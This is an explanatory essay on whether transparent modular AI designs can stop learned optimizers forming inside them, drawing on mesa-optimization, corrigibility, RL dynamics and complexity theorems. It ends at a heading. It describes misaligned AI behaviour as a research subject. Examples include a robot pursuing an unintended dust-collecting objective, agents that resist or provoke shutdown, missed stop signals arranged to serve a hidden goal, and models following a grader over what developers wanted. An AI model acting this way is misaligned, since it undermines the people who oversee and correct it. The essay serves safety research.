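# Can a transparent outer architecture prevent opaque learned optimizers from forming inside it?

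## What is a transparent outer architecture, and what could form inside it?

The outer architecture of an AI system is the part that people write and can read. It consists of the system's modules (separate components, each with an assigned role and defined inputs and outputs), the connections between them, any explicit rules, and the procedure that trains the rest of the system. What the system acquires through training is its learned content. In most current systems, this means the weights of neural networks, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, but it can also be rules, probabilities or program code. An outer architecture is transparent when a person can say what each piece is for and how the pieces fit together.

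Some researchers hope to get safety from such a layout. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) lists among his aims for advanced AI that systems be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning" (further training of a finished model). *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) presents a design with a perception module, a learned model that predicts the results of actions, a search over possible actions, and "guardrail objectives" that implement safety constraints. One concern about such designs is that a capable learner might fill a labelled module with heuristics that its designers cannot inspect, or with a search process of its own.

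### A household robot

A household robot might have four parts. A perception network turns camera images into a compact numerical description of the room. A world model takes that description and a proposed action, and predicts the description that would follow. A planner, which programmers wrote line by line, tries many action sequences on the world model and picks the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal. A list of rules, also written by people, requires the robot to move slowly near a child, never carry liquid over electronics, and stop when a person raises a hand.

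Researchers at Meta have built most of this machine. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) joined a perception network of about 1 billion parameters, trained on more than a million hours of internet video, to a world model of about 300 million parameters, trained on less than 62 hours of robot video. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) kept this layout, enlarged the world model to as many as 8 billion parameters, and used training data from 12 kinds of robot. The list of rules corresponds to LeCun's guardrails. *V-JEPA 2* included one simple guardrail, which prevented any single action from moving the robot's hand more than about 13 centimetres.

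The planner in both systems is an explicit search. A person supplies a picture of the desired end state, which the perception network encodes as *z*<sub>g</sub>. The planner then looks for the sequence of *H* actions that minimizes

‖*ẑ*<sub>t+H</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub>, …, *a*<sub>t+H−1</sub>) − *z*<sub>g</sub>‖₁

where *ẑ*<sub>t+H</sub> is the world model's prediction *H* steps ahead and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. In the version of Assran and colleagues, the planner draws a batch of random action sequences, runs each through the world model, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch around those. After several rounds it settles on one sequence. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

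Anyone who can program can follow this procedure, but much of what determines the robot's behaviour is inside *ẑ*. Zholus and colleagues varied the size of the world model while keeping the planner's settings fixed for each robot, apart from a longer planning horizon on harder tasks. In object-handling tasks, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp. Smaller models often opened it by accident and dropped the object. The formula above has no term for keeping the gripper closed, so the difference came from what the world model had learned.

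| Part | Source of its content | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Perception network | Training on video | Its layout and training objective |
| World model | Training on recorded robot movements | Its layout and training objective |
| Planner | Programmers | Every step |
| Rules | Programmers | Every rule, although "child" and "liquid" mean whatever the perception network detects as such |

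### Three things that can be transparent

Someone who calls this robot transparent may mean its training algorithm, the layout of its parts, or its learned content. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) helps to separate these meanings by distinguishing three kinds of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure, for example whether one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution.

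The training algorithm of the robot's world model is easy to read. It reduces the absolute difference between the predicted description of the next moment and the actual one. Lipton's standard is higher because it also requires a guarantee in advance that training will succeed on a new problem, which linear models have and deep networks lack. Fitted curves now partly substitute for that guarantee. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve relating prediction error to training compute on models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it forecast the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to within about 0.001, on errors of roughly 0.2. Such a curve is a good guide to how well a trained model will predict, but it gives no information about how the model makes its predictions.

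A transparent layout comes close to decomposability, but only at the level of the diagram. Lipton's criterion requires an explanation of every parameter, and naming four modules doesn't explain the parameters inside them. The names also reflect what the designers intended, so experiments are needed to determine whether the trained modules keep to their assigned roles.

No person can step through 8 billion weights, so ordinary reading can't make the learned content simulatable or decomposable. Zholus and colleagues trained a second network, a decoder, that turns the world model's predictions into video. The video shows a good deal about the predictions, such as whether an object keeps its identity, but not how the world model computed them. The decoder also generates three frames for every one it receives, so part of the video doesn't come from the world model.

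Replacing the network with rules would not automatically help either. Lipton argued that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a weight in a linear model, which is easy to read, can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the sign of the weight on vaccination may depend on whether the model also includes old age and infancy.

### Search, heuristics and learned optimizers

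Search here means generating candidate actions, plans or answers and choosing among them by a score, as the robot's planner does. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps situations to responses without comparing alternatives, such as "if there is glare on the floor, slow down."

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for search that arises through training. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap, the paper's example of something that isn't an optimizer, keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching, so the cap is optimized without being an optimizer. The paper puts ordinary image classifiers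 in the same category.

Training is a search through possible settings of the weights, so the training process is also an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. It is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces error. If the base optimizer produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The term describes the kind of algorithm the network implements and does not imply a small agent hiding inside it. The robot's planner is not a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote its search.

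A learned optimizer adds a second objective. The base objective is the criterion that people wrote down for training, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the learned search uses to rank candidates. Training selects for good results on the base objective, but several different mesa-objectives may produce the same results on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may head for the red objects.

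That example also shows why behaviour is weak evidence of search. An agent that compares routes by how quickly they reach something red will go to the red objects, and so will an agent with a simple heuristic for turning towards red. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, and Hubinger and colleagues conceded that this would be hard to determine for any given network without a general and precise definition of "optimizer". They expected that many models at the time consisted of finely tuned heuristics, and that learned search would become more likely as tasks grew more varied.

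### Three claims that are easy to run together

Warnings about hidden optimizers often combine three claims: the learned content is hard to read, it contains search, and this search has an objective nobody chose. The robot's learned content can be hard to read without containing search, and it can contain search with an objective that someone chose.

Suppose the perception network consists of a hundred thousand overlapping heuristics, one of which marks a surface as wet whenever a certain pattern of glare appears. No engineer could list them all, and some would misfire on polished stone. The network's content would be opaque, even though nothing in it weighs alternatives.

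Suppose instead that the network identifies half-hidden objects by generating several guesses (kettle, jug, watering can), computing what each would look like from the camera's position, and returning the one that best fits the image. The learned content then contains a search algorithm, which the engineers may not have expected. But the search scores guesses by how well they fit the image, so if the engineers trained the network for accurate recognition, the search serves the goal they intended.

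Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose search has an objective nobody chose, which is to maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, so the robot cleans well and gets a high score. In a new home, it finds a richer source in a potted plant and vacuums out the soil.

Their robot chooses its own actions, whereas the modular robot's actions are chosen by its written planner. If engineers train the modular robot's world model purely to predict, it is hard to see what would favour an objective about dust. But suppose they later adjust all the learned parts together to raise a score for clean floors, which is called end-to-end training. A world model whose predictions made dusty places look closer to the goal might then do well in every training home, and the unchanged planner would follow those predictions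 to the plant pot.

Search does not have to be opaque, either, since the planner is a search that anybody can read. It is also unsettled how much the danger depends on search. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they added that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### Why the distinction matters for corrigibility

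Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible system. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the usual reason not to expect corrigibility by default, which is that a system that pursues a goal has an instrumental reason to keep that goal from being changed.

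Even the written part of the problem is hard to get right. Suppose an agent earns its normal task score if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent can have an incentive to prevent the press if the reward is too low, or to provoke it if the reward is too high. In their simplest model, the two incentives cancel when the reward equals the most the agent could have earned if nobody had pressed the button.

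Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, went further with a transparent structure. Five separate scores, for deference to the human, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, enter a weighted sum in which the safety scores dominate. In a one-round game, an agent that maximizes this sum exactly will always wait for human approval when it can. For an agent with learned scores, Nayebi proved a bound:

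Pr(failure) ≤ *C* (*ε*<sub>ctrl</sub> + 4*ε*<sub>model</sub>)

Here *ε*<sub>ctrl</sub> measures how far the agent's choices fall short of the best possible, *ε*<sub>model</sub> is an upper bound on the gap between the learned total score and the true one, and *C* is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins. With every margin equal to 1, perfect planning and a model error of 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 12%. The bound *ε*<sub>model</sub> is hard to meet because it must hold for every possible history of the game. A low average error on test data does not establish it, since one badly misjudged situation is enough to violate it. Nayebi leaves meeting this condition to data coverage and generalization, so it depends on the learned content.

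The robot's rule about the raised hand has the same weak point. Programmers can prove that the motors halt whenever a variable named "stop requested" is true, but the perception network sets that variable. If the network is merely opaque, it will miss some hands, in poor light or at odd angles, and the robot will keep moving without breaking its rule. If the learned parts contained a search that ranked outcomes by dust collected, the misses could occur where stopping would most reduce the amount collected. Tests in ordinary rooms might reveal the first pattern but not the second.

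Roboticists already face the milder form of this gap. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that moves a lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher. The arm keeps its required distance from the pitcher, but the pitcher still falls off the table. They argue that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied a particular representation, on particular evidence, at a particular time.

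*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) gives rough figures for where failures arise in a system named CORE. CORE uses a network that takes in images and text to infer which safety rules apply, and a mathematical barrier to enforce them. In tests, it failed in 3.3% of trials because the network missed a rule, and in 1.7% because noisy depth readings put obstacles where there were none. Tsai and colleagues observe that none of the failures came from enforcing a correct boundary.

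Hubinger and colleagues likewise concluded that even if people could write down an objective that would make any system optimizing it corrigible, training on it might produce a learned optimizer with a different objective, and that optimizer might not be corrigible. They compared this to a corrigible agent building an incorrigible successor, which the fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues forbids. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which studies agents that infer what people want from what people do, adds that a shutdown button is meant for cases where every other assurance has failed. A guarantee of shutdown that depends on the system's own model being sound may therefore fail in exactly those cases.

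## Why would a capable learner develop its own search?

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect search inside a trained network. First, search works out a response to each task as it arises, which helps when tasks vary widely. Second, a search procedure can be far shorter than a list of all the responses it would produce.

### Where the selection happens

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and finding a good one requires selecting from the possible policies. Hubinger and colleagues measure this selection in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies remaining. If only 8 of 1,024 possible policies are good enough, narrowing the set to those 8 takes seven bits.

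Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network into a collection of good heuristics, or the trained network can do part of it while running by comparing options in the current case. Tic-tac-toe needs no search at run time, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Chess, Go and shogi have far too many positions for that, and the best programs in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a tree search written by programmers. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network trained to play chess well without that hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like it.

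Varied tasks favour search because a heuristic must work in every case the network encounters, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current one. A search can also handle a new case immediately, without the further training that heuristics need to improve.

Evolution offers a parallel, though Hubinger and colleagues call it only an evocative analogy. Plants mostly follow fixed responses, which must be simple to work across a wide range of conditions. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in situations their ancestors never met. In *The forces at hand* (2026), a mathematical model of how learning evolves, the benefit of plasticity (an individual's capacity to change during its lifetime) is proportional to the rate at which the environment changes. Selection favours plasticity only above a threshold rate of change, and the threshold is lower when individuals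 can learn more from one another. The parallel is imperfect, however, because plasticity includes more than search, and an environment that changes over time is different from a variety of tasks.

### One maze, ten thousand turns

The argument from compression applies even when the task hardly varies. Suppose a network must output a path through one very long maze. It could store the route turn by turn, which takes 10,000 bits if there are 10,000 junctions with two exits each. Or it could store a procedure that reads the map, tries passages and backs out of dead ends. The procedure takes a few lines of code however long the maze is. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training favours short descriptions, it might find the general procedure even when it uses only one maze.

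There is some reason to think training favours learned optimizers, because neural networks tend to fit simple functions to data even without an added penalty for complexity, and a network with a limited number of weights has to use them efficiently.

The procedure can be short because it gets the details from the map at run time. Compression helps most when tasks differ in their details but share a structure, as chess positions do. It doesn't help when the input contains no pattern to exploit, and Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on random noise.

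But search is only one kind of short, general procedure. A person can get through many mazes by keeping one hand on the right-hand wall. This rule works whenever all the walls connect to the outer wall, and it never compares routes, so it counts as a heuristic. It may well be a shorter procedure than search. But if training rewards finding the shortest path, wall-following will often do badly, and a longer procedure that compares routes becomes worthwhile.

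On the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan asked Evan Hubinger why simplicity should matter so much when gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour. Hubinger replied that search and heuristics can behave alike, so performance can't determine which one training produces. That depends on the inductive biases of training, which are its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The compression argument therefore holds only if search is simple as a pattern of weights, the form in which gradient descent has to build it. A procedure that takes a few lines of code may not be simple in that form.

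### A toy model with numbers

Hubinger and colleagues condensed the argument about varied tasks into a formula. Training chooses *x* to maximize

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

- *P* is the optimization power of the training process, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *N* is the number of task instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy.
- *x* is the number of bits of selection that the trained network performs each time it runs.
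- *f*(*x*) is the amount of *P* that training must spend to produce a network capable of that much search.

Training uses the rest of the budget, *P* − *f*(*x*), to tune heuristics, and has to divide it among the *N* instances. The network's own search power, *x*, doesn't have to be divided, because the network can apply all of it to whichever instance it faces.

The paper doesn't specify *f*. Suppose *P* = 1000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², so that each extra bit of search takes more optimization power than the last. Setting the derivative, 1 − 2*x*/*N*, to zero gives the best value, *x* = *N*/2.

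With 10 instances, the best *x* is 5. The search uses 25 bits and leaves 975 for tuning, or 97.5 per instance. Adding *x* gives a total of 102.5. Without search, the total is 100, so search is barely worth having.

With 60 instances, the best *x* is 30. Search then uses 900 bits and leaves 100 for tuning, or 1.7 per instance. The total is 31.7, against 16.7 without search, and nearly all of the selection happens inside the network. Above about 63 instances, search uses the whole budget and *x* stays at 31.6. The total for 60 instances is still much lower than for 10, so search makes up for only part of what the system loses when training has to cover more instances.

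Developers are now deliberately making training more varied. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the labs' main strategy as training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of diverse environments, in the hope of producing general problem-solving skills.

### Shared heuristics and the cost of search

*N* counts only instances that need completely distinct policies, so having thousands of environments doesn't put *N* in the thousands. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the count depends on how you divide up the environment. A robot that tidies 60 kitchens has to learn 60 layouts, but in every kitchen it should keep its gripper closed while carrying a cup.

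Suppose a tenth of the tuning goes into heuristics that help everywhere, and training divides the other nine-tenths as before. Each instance then receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) × (0.1 + 0.9/*N*) + *x*

For 60 instances, the best *x* falls from 30 to about 4.3, and search supplies less than 4% of the total. Adding instances hardly raises the best *x*, which never exceeds 5 however large *N* becomes. A modest amount of sharing therefore removes most of the pull towards search.

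The pull toward learned search returns if the shared heuristics run out. Suppose they can contribute at most 20 bits to each instance, and training has already used part of its budget to obtain all 20. Dividing the rest of the budget is then the original problem, and the best *x* for 60 instances is 30 again. Chess is probably like this. General principles such as controlling the centre help in most positions, but a strong player also has to calculate.

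The formula also assumes that the difficulty of finding a search procedure doesn't depend on *N*. Hubinger and colleagues argue that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, although they don't expect the difficulty to be completely independent of *N*. Their argument is plausible for the loop that generates and compares options, but a search also has to predict where each option would lead, and prediction can be the hard part. In Meta's robots, most of the complexity is in the world model, not the planner.

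If every new kind of task requires new predictive knowledge, search takes more resources as *N* grows. For example, *f*(*x*) could be *Nx*²/10, which equals the original *x*² when *N* is 10. The best *x* is then 5 for both 10 and 60 instances.

These two assumptions are hard to satisfy together because the instances must differ too much for any one heuristic to work on all of them, yet be similar enough that one search procedure can. Mazes and board games come close to satisfying both, because their rules stay fixed while the right moves change. It is less clear how many practical tasks have this structure.

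### Whether training can get there

The formula also assumes that training can compare every possible network and pick the best *x*. Gradient descent changes the current network in small steps, so it can reach a network that searches only if there is a path to it along which performance rises at nearly every step. Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves at all. For example, a routine that proposes plans is useless until something can score them.

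To model this problem, suppose any amount of search takes a fixed 100 bits on top of *x*². For 60 instances, the best amount of search still gives a higher total than no search, 30 compared with 16.7. But the first trace of search lowers the total from 16.7 to 15, and the total doesn't recover until *x* reaches about 1.7, so a training process that only moved uphill would never develop search. For 10 instances, search no longer raises the total, even if training could jump straight to the best amount.

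| Assumption | Best *x*, 10 instances | Search's share of the total | Best *x*, 60 instances | Search's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 | 5% | 30 | 95% |
| A tenth of tuning helps everywhere | 2.6 | 1% | 4.3 | 4% |
| Cost of search grows with *N* | 5 | 5% | 5 | 26% |
| Start-up cost of 100 bits | 0 | 0% | 30 | 100% |

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so what the system can learn depends partly on what it happens to try. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined this with a game in which a familiar key usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When switches made up 1 in 23 decisions in the models' original training data, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch, and RL closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When switches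 were rare in the data, RL strengthened the models' existing preference instead.

However, a system doesn't have to try the strategy in every situation. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Presumably, what it had learned under the other rules carried over.

RL can strengthen a habit of comparing alternatives only if the model sometimes compares them already and does better for it. Human writing contains many examples of people weighing options, so a language model trained on it may start much closer to search than a game-playing network with random weights. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the influence of the starting model as a rich-get-richer effect.

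### Strategies that work across environments

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines the related problem of why some of a model's traits become more common during RL. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that training puts on a trait as measurable quantities, and the team checked it on several RL pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning.

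An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how such a prediction can arise. Let *p* be the fraction of attempts in which a model seeks reward, *s* its average reward in those attempts, and *l* its average reward when it relies on skills specific to one environment. Its expected reward is then

*p* *s* + (1 − *p*) *l*

If training adjusts the log-odds of *p* in the direction that raises this sum, the size of the adjustment is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*). When *p* is 0.001 and *s* exceeds *l* by 0.5, this product is only about 0.0005. The local skills, which the model uses in 99.9% of attempts, may improve enough to close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common.

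Adding environments can shift learning from local skills to reward-seeking. If reward-seeking transfers between environments and local skills don't, each added environment strengthens the push towards reward-seeking everywhere, while local skills still have to improve one environment at a time. Above a critical number of environments, reward-seeking prevails over local skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher that number, and the relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

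Variety thus matters in *Physics of RL* because it gives a transferable strategy more chances to spread, whereas in the 2019 formula it matters because it spreads the tuning more thinly. *Physics of RL* also accounts for how often a strategy occurs at the start and how quickly it improves, which the 2019 formula leaves out. But it builds in much of its conclusion by assuming that reward-seeking has an initial advantage and transfers well. It also acknowledges that a model could in principle earn high reward by memorizing a good action for every training environment.

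None of this requires search. A model could seek reward through a simple habit, such as finding the automatic tests and doing whatever passes them. A chess network could compare thousands of lines of play without representing reward. One reader of *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic also transfers well between environments and isn't reward-seeking. Redwood Research, whose behavioral selection model underlies this approach, explicitly treats motivations as a way to predict an AI's outputs and makes no claim about the mechanisms inside it.

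*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), from Apollo Research, also bears more directly on whether training produces an objective that nobody chose than on whether it produces search. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success, and substitutes RL reward for reproductive success. In a system small enough to calculate exactly, traits that correlated with reward became more common, traits that correlated negatively became rarer, and the equation tracked both closely. A habit of internal search could be such a trait, but researchers would need a way to detect it before they could apply the equation to it.

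Reward-seeking doesn't always increase during RL, either. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another, and found that versions from later in RL followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and found no such effect. The two models differ in too many ways to show whether the variety of their training explains the different results.

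### Where the layout comes in

Hubinger and colleagues' formula includes the training budget, the number of task instances, the amount of search, and how much of the budget that search uses. It doesn't include the number of modules, their names, or how easily a person can follow the connections between them. The same diagram could describe two household robots even if engineers trained one on 10 kinds of chore and the other on 60.

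The capacity of the learned part matters more, because it limits what training can find. A lookup table that learns a separate answer for every input can never become an optimizer. Larger networks can represent more algorithms, including ones that search. Memory also helps, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected training to produce mostly heuristics, because developers then used far more computation to train a model than to run it. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* observes that models now take on harder problems over increasingly long spans. This leaves more room for selection at run time.

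The layout matters because it determines which task each learned part performs. A module that only marks wet patches on a floor has a narrow job, and heuristics may be enough. A single network that turns camera images into motor commands has to handle every chore in every home. But a named module can still have a broad job. The robot's world model has to predict what happens in a room, including what the people who live there will do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour may require something like human judgment, including reasons for choosing one thing over another. A network that learned this could reuse the same machinery for its own optimization.

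A layout can also include a hand-written search, as the household robot's does, which may reduce the benefit of learning another one. The connections between modules determine which score each module is trained on. If a world model is trained only to predict, training favors an internal search only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the extra computation. If the whole robot is trained end to end for clean floors, training could also reward the world model for searching for predictions that steer the planner.

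## Do any theorems show that a capable learner must be complex inside?

The arguments for learned search depend on assumptions about training, such as how many resources a search procedure needs and how many heuristics the tasks share. A theorem that derived what a learner must contain from what it can do could avoid those assumptions. Two results come close, though neither implies that the learner searches. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity must be roughly that complex. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment.

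### A sequence that defeats its predictor

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it on some fixed general-purpose computer. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because most such sequences have no program much shorter than a list of the flips. Choosing a different computer changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that simulates one computer on the other. The measure also applies to programs, so the complexity of a predictor *p*, written *K*(*p*), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

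Legg studied predictors that read the bits of a sequence so far and output a guess at the next one. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any predictor *p*. Run it before it has seen anything and write down the opposite of its guess. Show it that bit, write down the opposite of its next guess, and continue for ever. The predictor is wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence, *ω*.
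2. A program that outputs *ω* needs only a copy of *p* and a short loop that runs *p*, flips the answer and appends it. So *K*(*ω*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *c* is the length of the loop.
3. Suppose *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It can't learn *ω*, so *K*(*ω*) must be greater than *n*.
4. Therefore *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

If the loop takes 200 bits, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must have a complexity of at least 999,800 bits. Randomizing the guesses doesn't help much, because the loop can estimate the predictor's probabilities and append whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does no better than chance.

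The bound is nearly tight. Legg also constructed a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* and has a length of at most *n* + 1 + 2 log₂(*n* + 1) bits, plus a constant. For *n* = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits plus the constant. Most of this length encodes a single number, *h*, the count of programs of up to *n* bits that produce output forever. After seeing *k* bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have each produced *k* + 1 bits. It then finds one of these whose first *k* output bits match the data and predicts its next bit. Once *k* is large enough, only programs that produce output forever reach *k* + 1 bits, and those that generate a different sequence no longer match the data.

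### What the bound leaves open

The theorem bounds the complexity of the predictor's program before it receives any data. The predictor can acquire far more complexity from the data. A short program that looks for repetition can learn any repeating sequence, even if the repeated block is a million random bits. Once it has seen the block, its predictions depend on a million bits that were not in the original program.

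The same can happen when a short training procedure fills a network with complicated learned content, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will. For a short outer architecture that starts with blank weights, the theorem implies only that the system will fail on some fairly simple sequence.

The result also depends heavily on the demand for success on every sequence. Legg showed that the sequences requiring complex predictors take extraordinarily long to compute. A single short predictor will learn every sequence for which some program can produce the first *n* bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large *n*. After seeing *n* bits, this predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and follows the first one whose output matches those bits. It would therefore learn any sequence that a real computer could generate at length.

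This predictor would be useless in practice, since after 50 bits it would need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to make its next guess. A capable predictor can therefore be short if it is allowed to be extremely slow. Legg noted that the lower bound also holds for measures of complexity that count running time as well as length. But a bound on the combined measure doesn't determine how much of the complexity is length.

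Something complex can still be readable. A telephone directory has a high Kolmogorov complexity, yet anyone can look up a number in it. The near-optimal predictor above is a search through programs, but one paragraph can describe it. Its long number has an exact meaning, even though nobody could work out its value for large *n*. Conversely, some very short programs behave in ways that nobody can foresee.

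The same paper also shows that, in any consistent and sufficiently expressive formal system, once *n* is large enough, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. If such proofs existed for every *n*, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print the predictor. That program would need only about log₂ *n* bits plus a constant, but the predictor it printed would have a complexity of at least about *n*, which is a contradiction for large *n*. Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system. The result rules out proofs of a very sweeping claim about ability, but programmers can still prove narrower claims, such as that the written part of the household robot's stop rule works.

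### From training code to a trained language model

The 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* applies the theorem to language models by treating the trained model, rather than the code that trains it, as the predictor. People care about what the model does after training, when its weights are usually fixed but it still picks up patterns from the text in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. The training code for a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is fairly simple, but the trained model's program includes its billions of weights.

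That step is sound but limited. What counts as learned content during training becomes the predictor's own program once the model is in use, so the bound can apply to it. Anyone with the training code, data and random seed could regenerate the weights, so the trained model can't be much more complex than those three together. If the code and seed are short and the model can learn every sequence up to a high *n*, most of its complexity must have come from the data, however the model is divided into modules.

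The weak point is the premise that the model can learn every such sequence. Nobody has shown this for a language model at any substantial *n*, and a model with a limited prompt length can't satisfy a definition that refers to endless sequences. A model may predict the sequences people care about very well and still fail on the one constructed to contradict its predictions.

A follow-up post, *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, calls the argument incomplete and reports a small experiment. (Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that weighs every possible program, favours short ones, and cannot be computed.) The experiment used 10,000 binary sequences generated by random programs. GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on ordinary text, predicted these sequences far better than statistical models that looked only at the last few bits, and almost as well as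 a transformer trained specifically, but only briefly, on such sequences.

Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better, although they did slightly better on long sequences. So the experiment gives little evidence that the amount of learned content limited performance. An average over sampled sequences also couldn't establish success on all sequences.

*Glass box learners want to be black box* is, by its own description, intuitive speculation. Its author thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He or she also suspects that even the simplest such algorithms would have problems with inner optimization. The theorem doesn't support that suspicion. It does give some support to the idea that the algorithm would end up looking like noise, mostly through the less formal point that knowledge of a complicated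 world is itself complicated.

### Capable agents and world models

Richens and colleagues start from an agent's success at achieving goals. The environment has a finite number of states, such as "cup on table" and "cup in gripper", and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. *P* is the fixed probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for example that closing the gripper around a cup produces a firm grasp. A world model is a set of estimates, *P̂*, of all these probabilities.

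A goal is a list of subgoals that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between several such lists. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest list. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most *δ* up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. For example, if *δ* = 0.1 and a perfect agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

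The theorem is that, for *n* greater than 1, the policy of such an agent is enough to determine estimates that satisfy

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the numerator is 0.5. The error is at most about 0.24 at *n* = 11, where the denominator is 9, and at most about 0.07 at *n* = 101, where the denominator is 90. An agent that can handle goals with a hundred subgoals must therefore contain enough information to estimate a probability of 0.5 as between 0.43 and 0.57.

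| Failure rate *δ* | Largest error at *n* = 11 | At *n* = 101 | At *n* = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The table uses *P* = 0.5 throughout, so the entry of 0.71 is no constraint. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have a good model if that rate holds at great depth.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For *P* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. The bound therefore doesn't rule out an agent that has never learned that a cup breaks one time in a hundred.

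### Reading the model from the agent's choices

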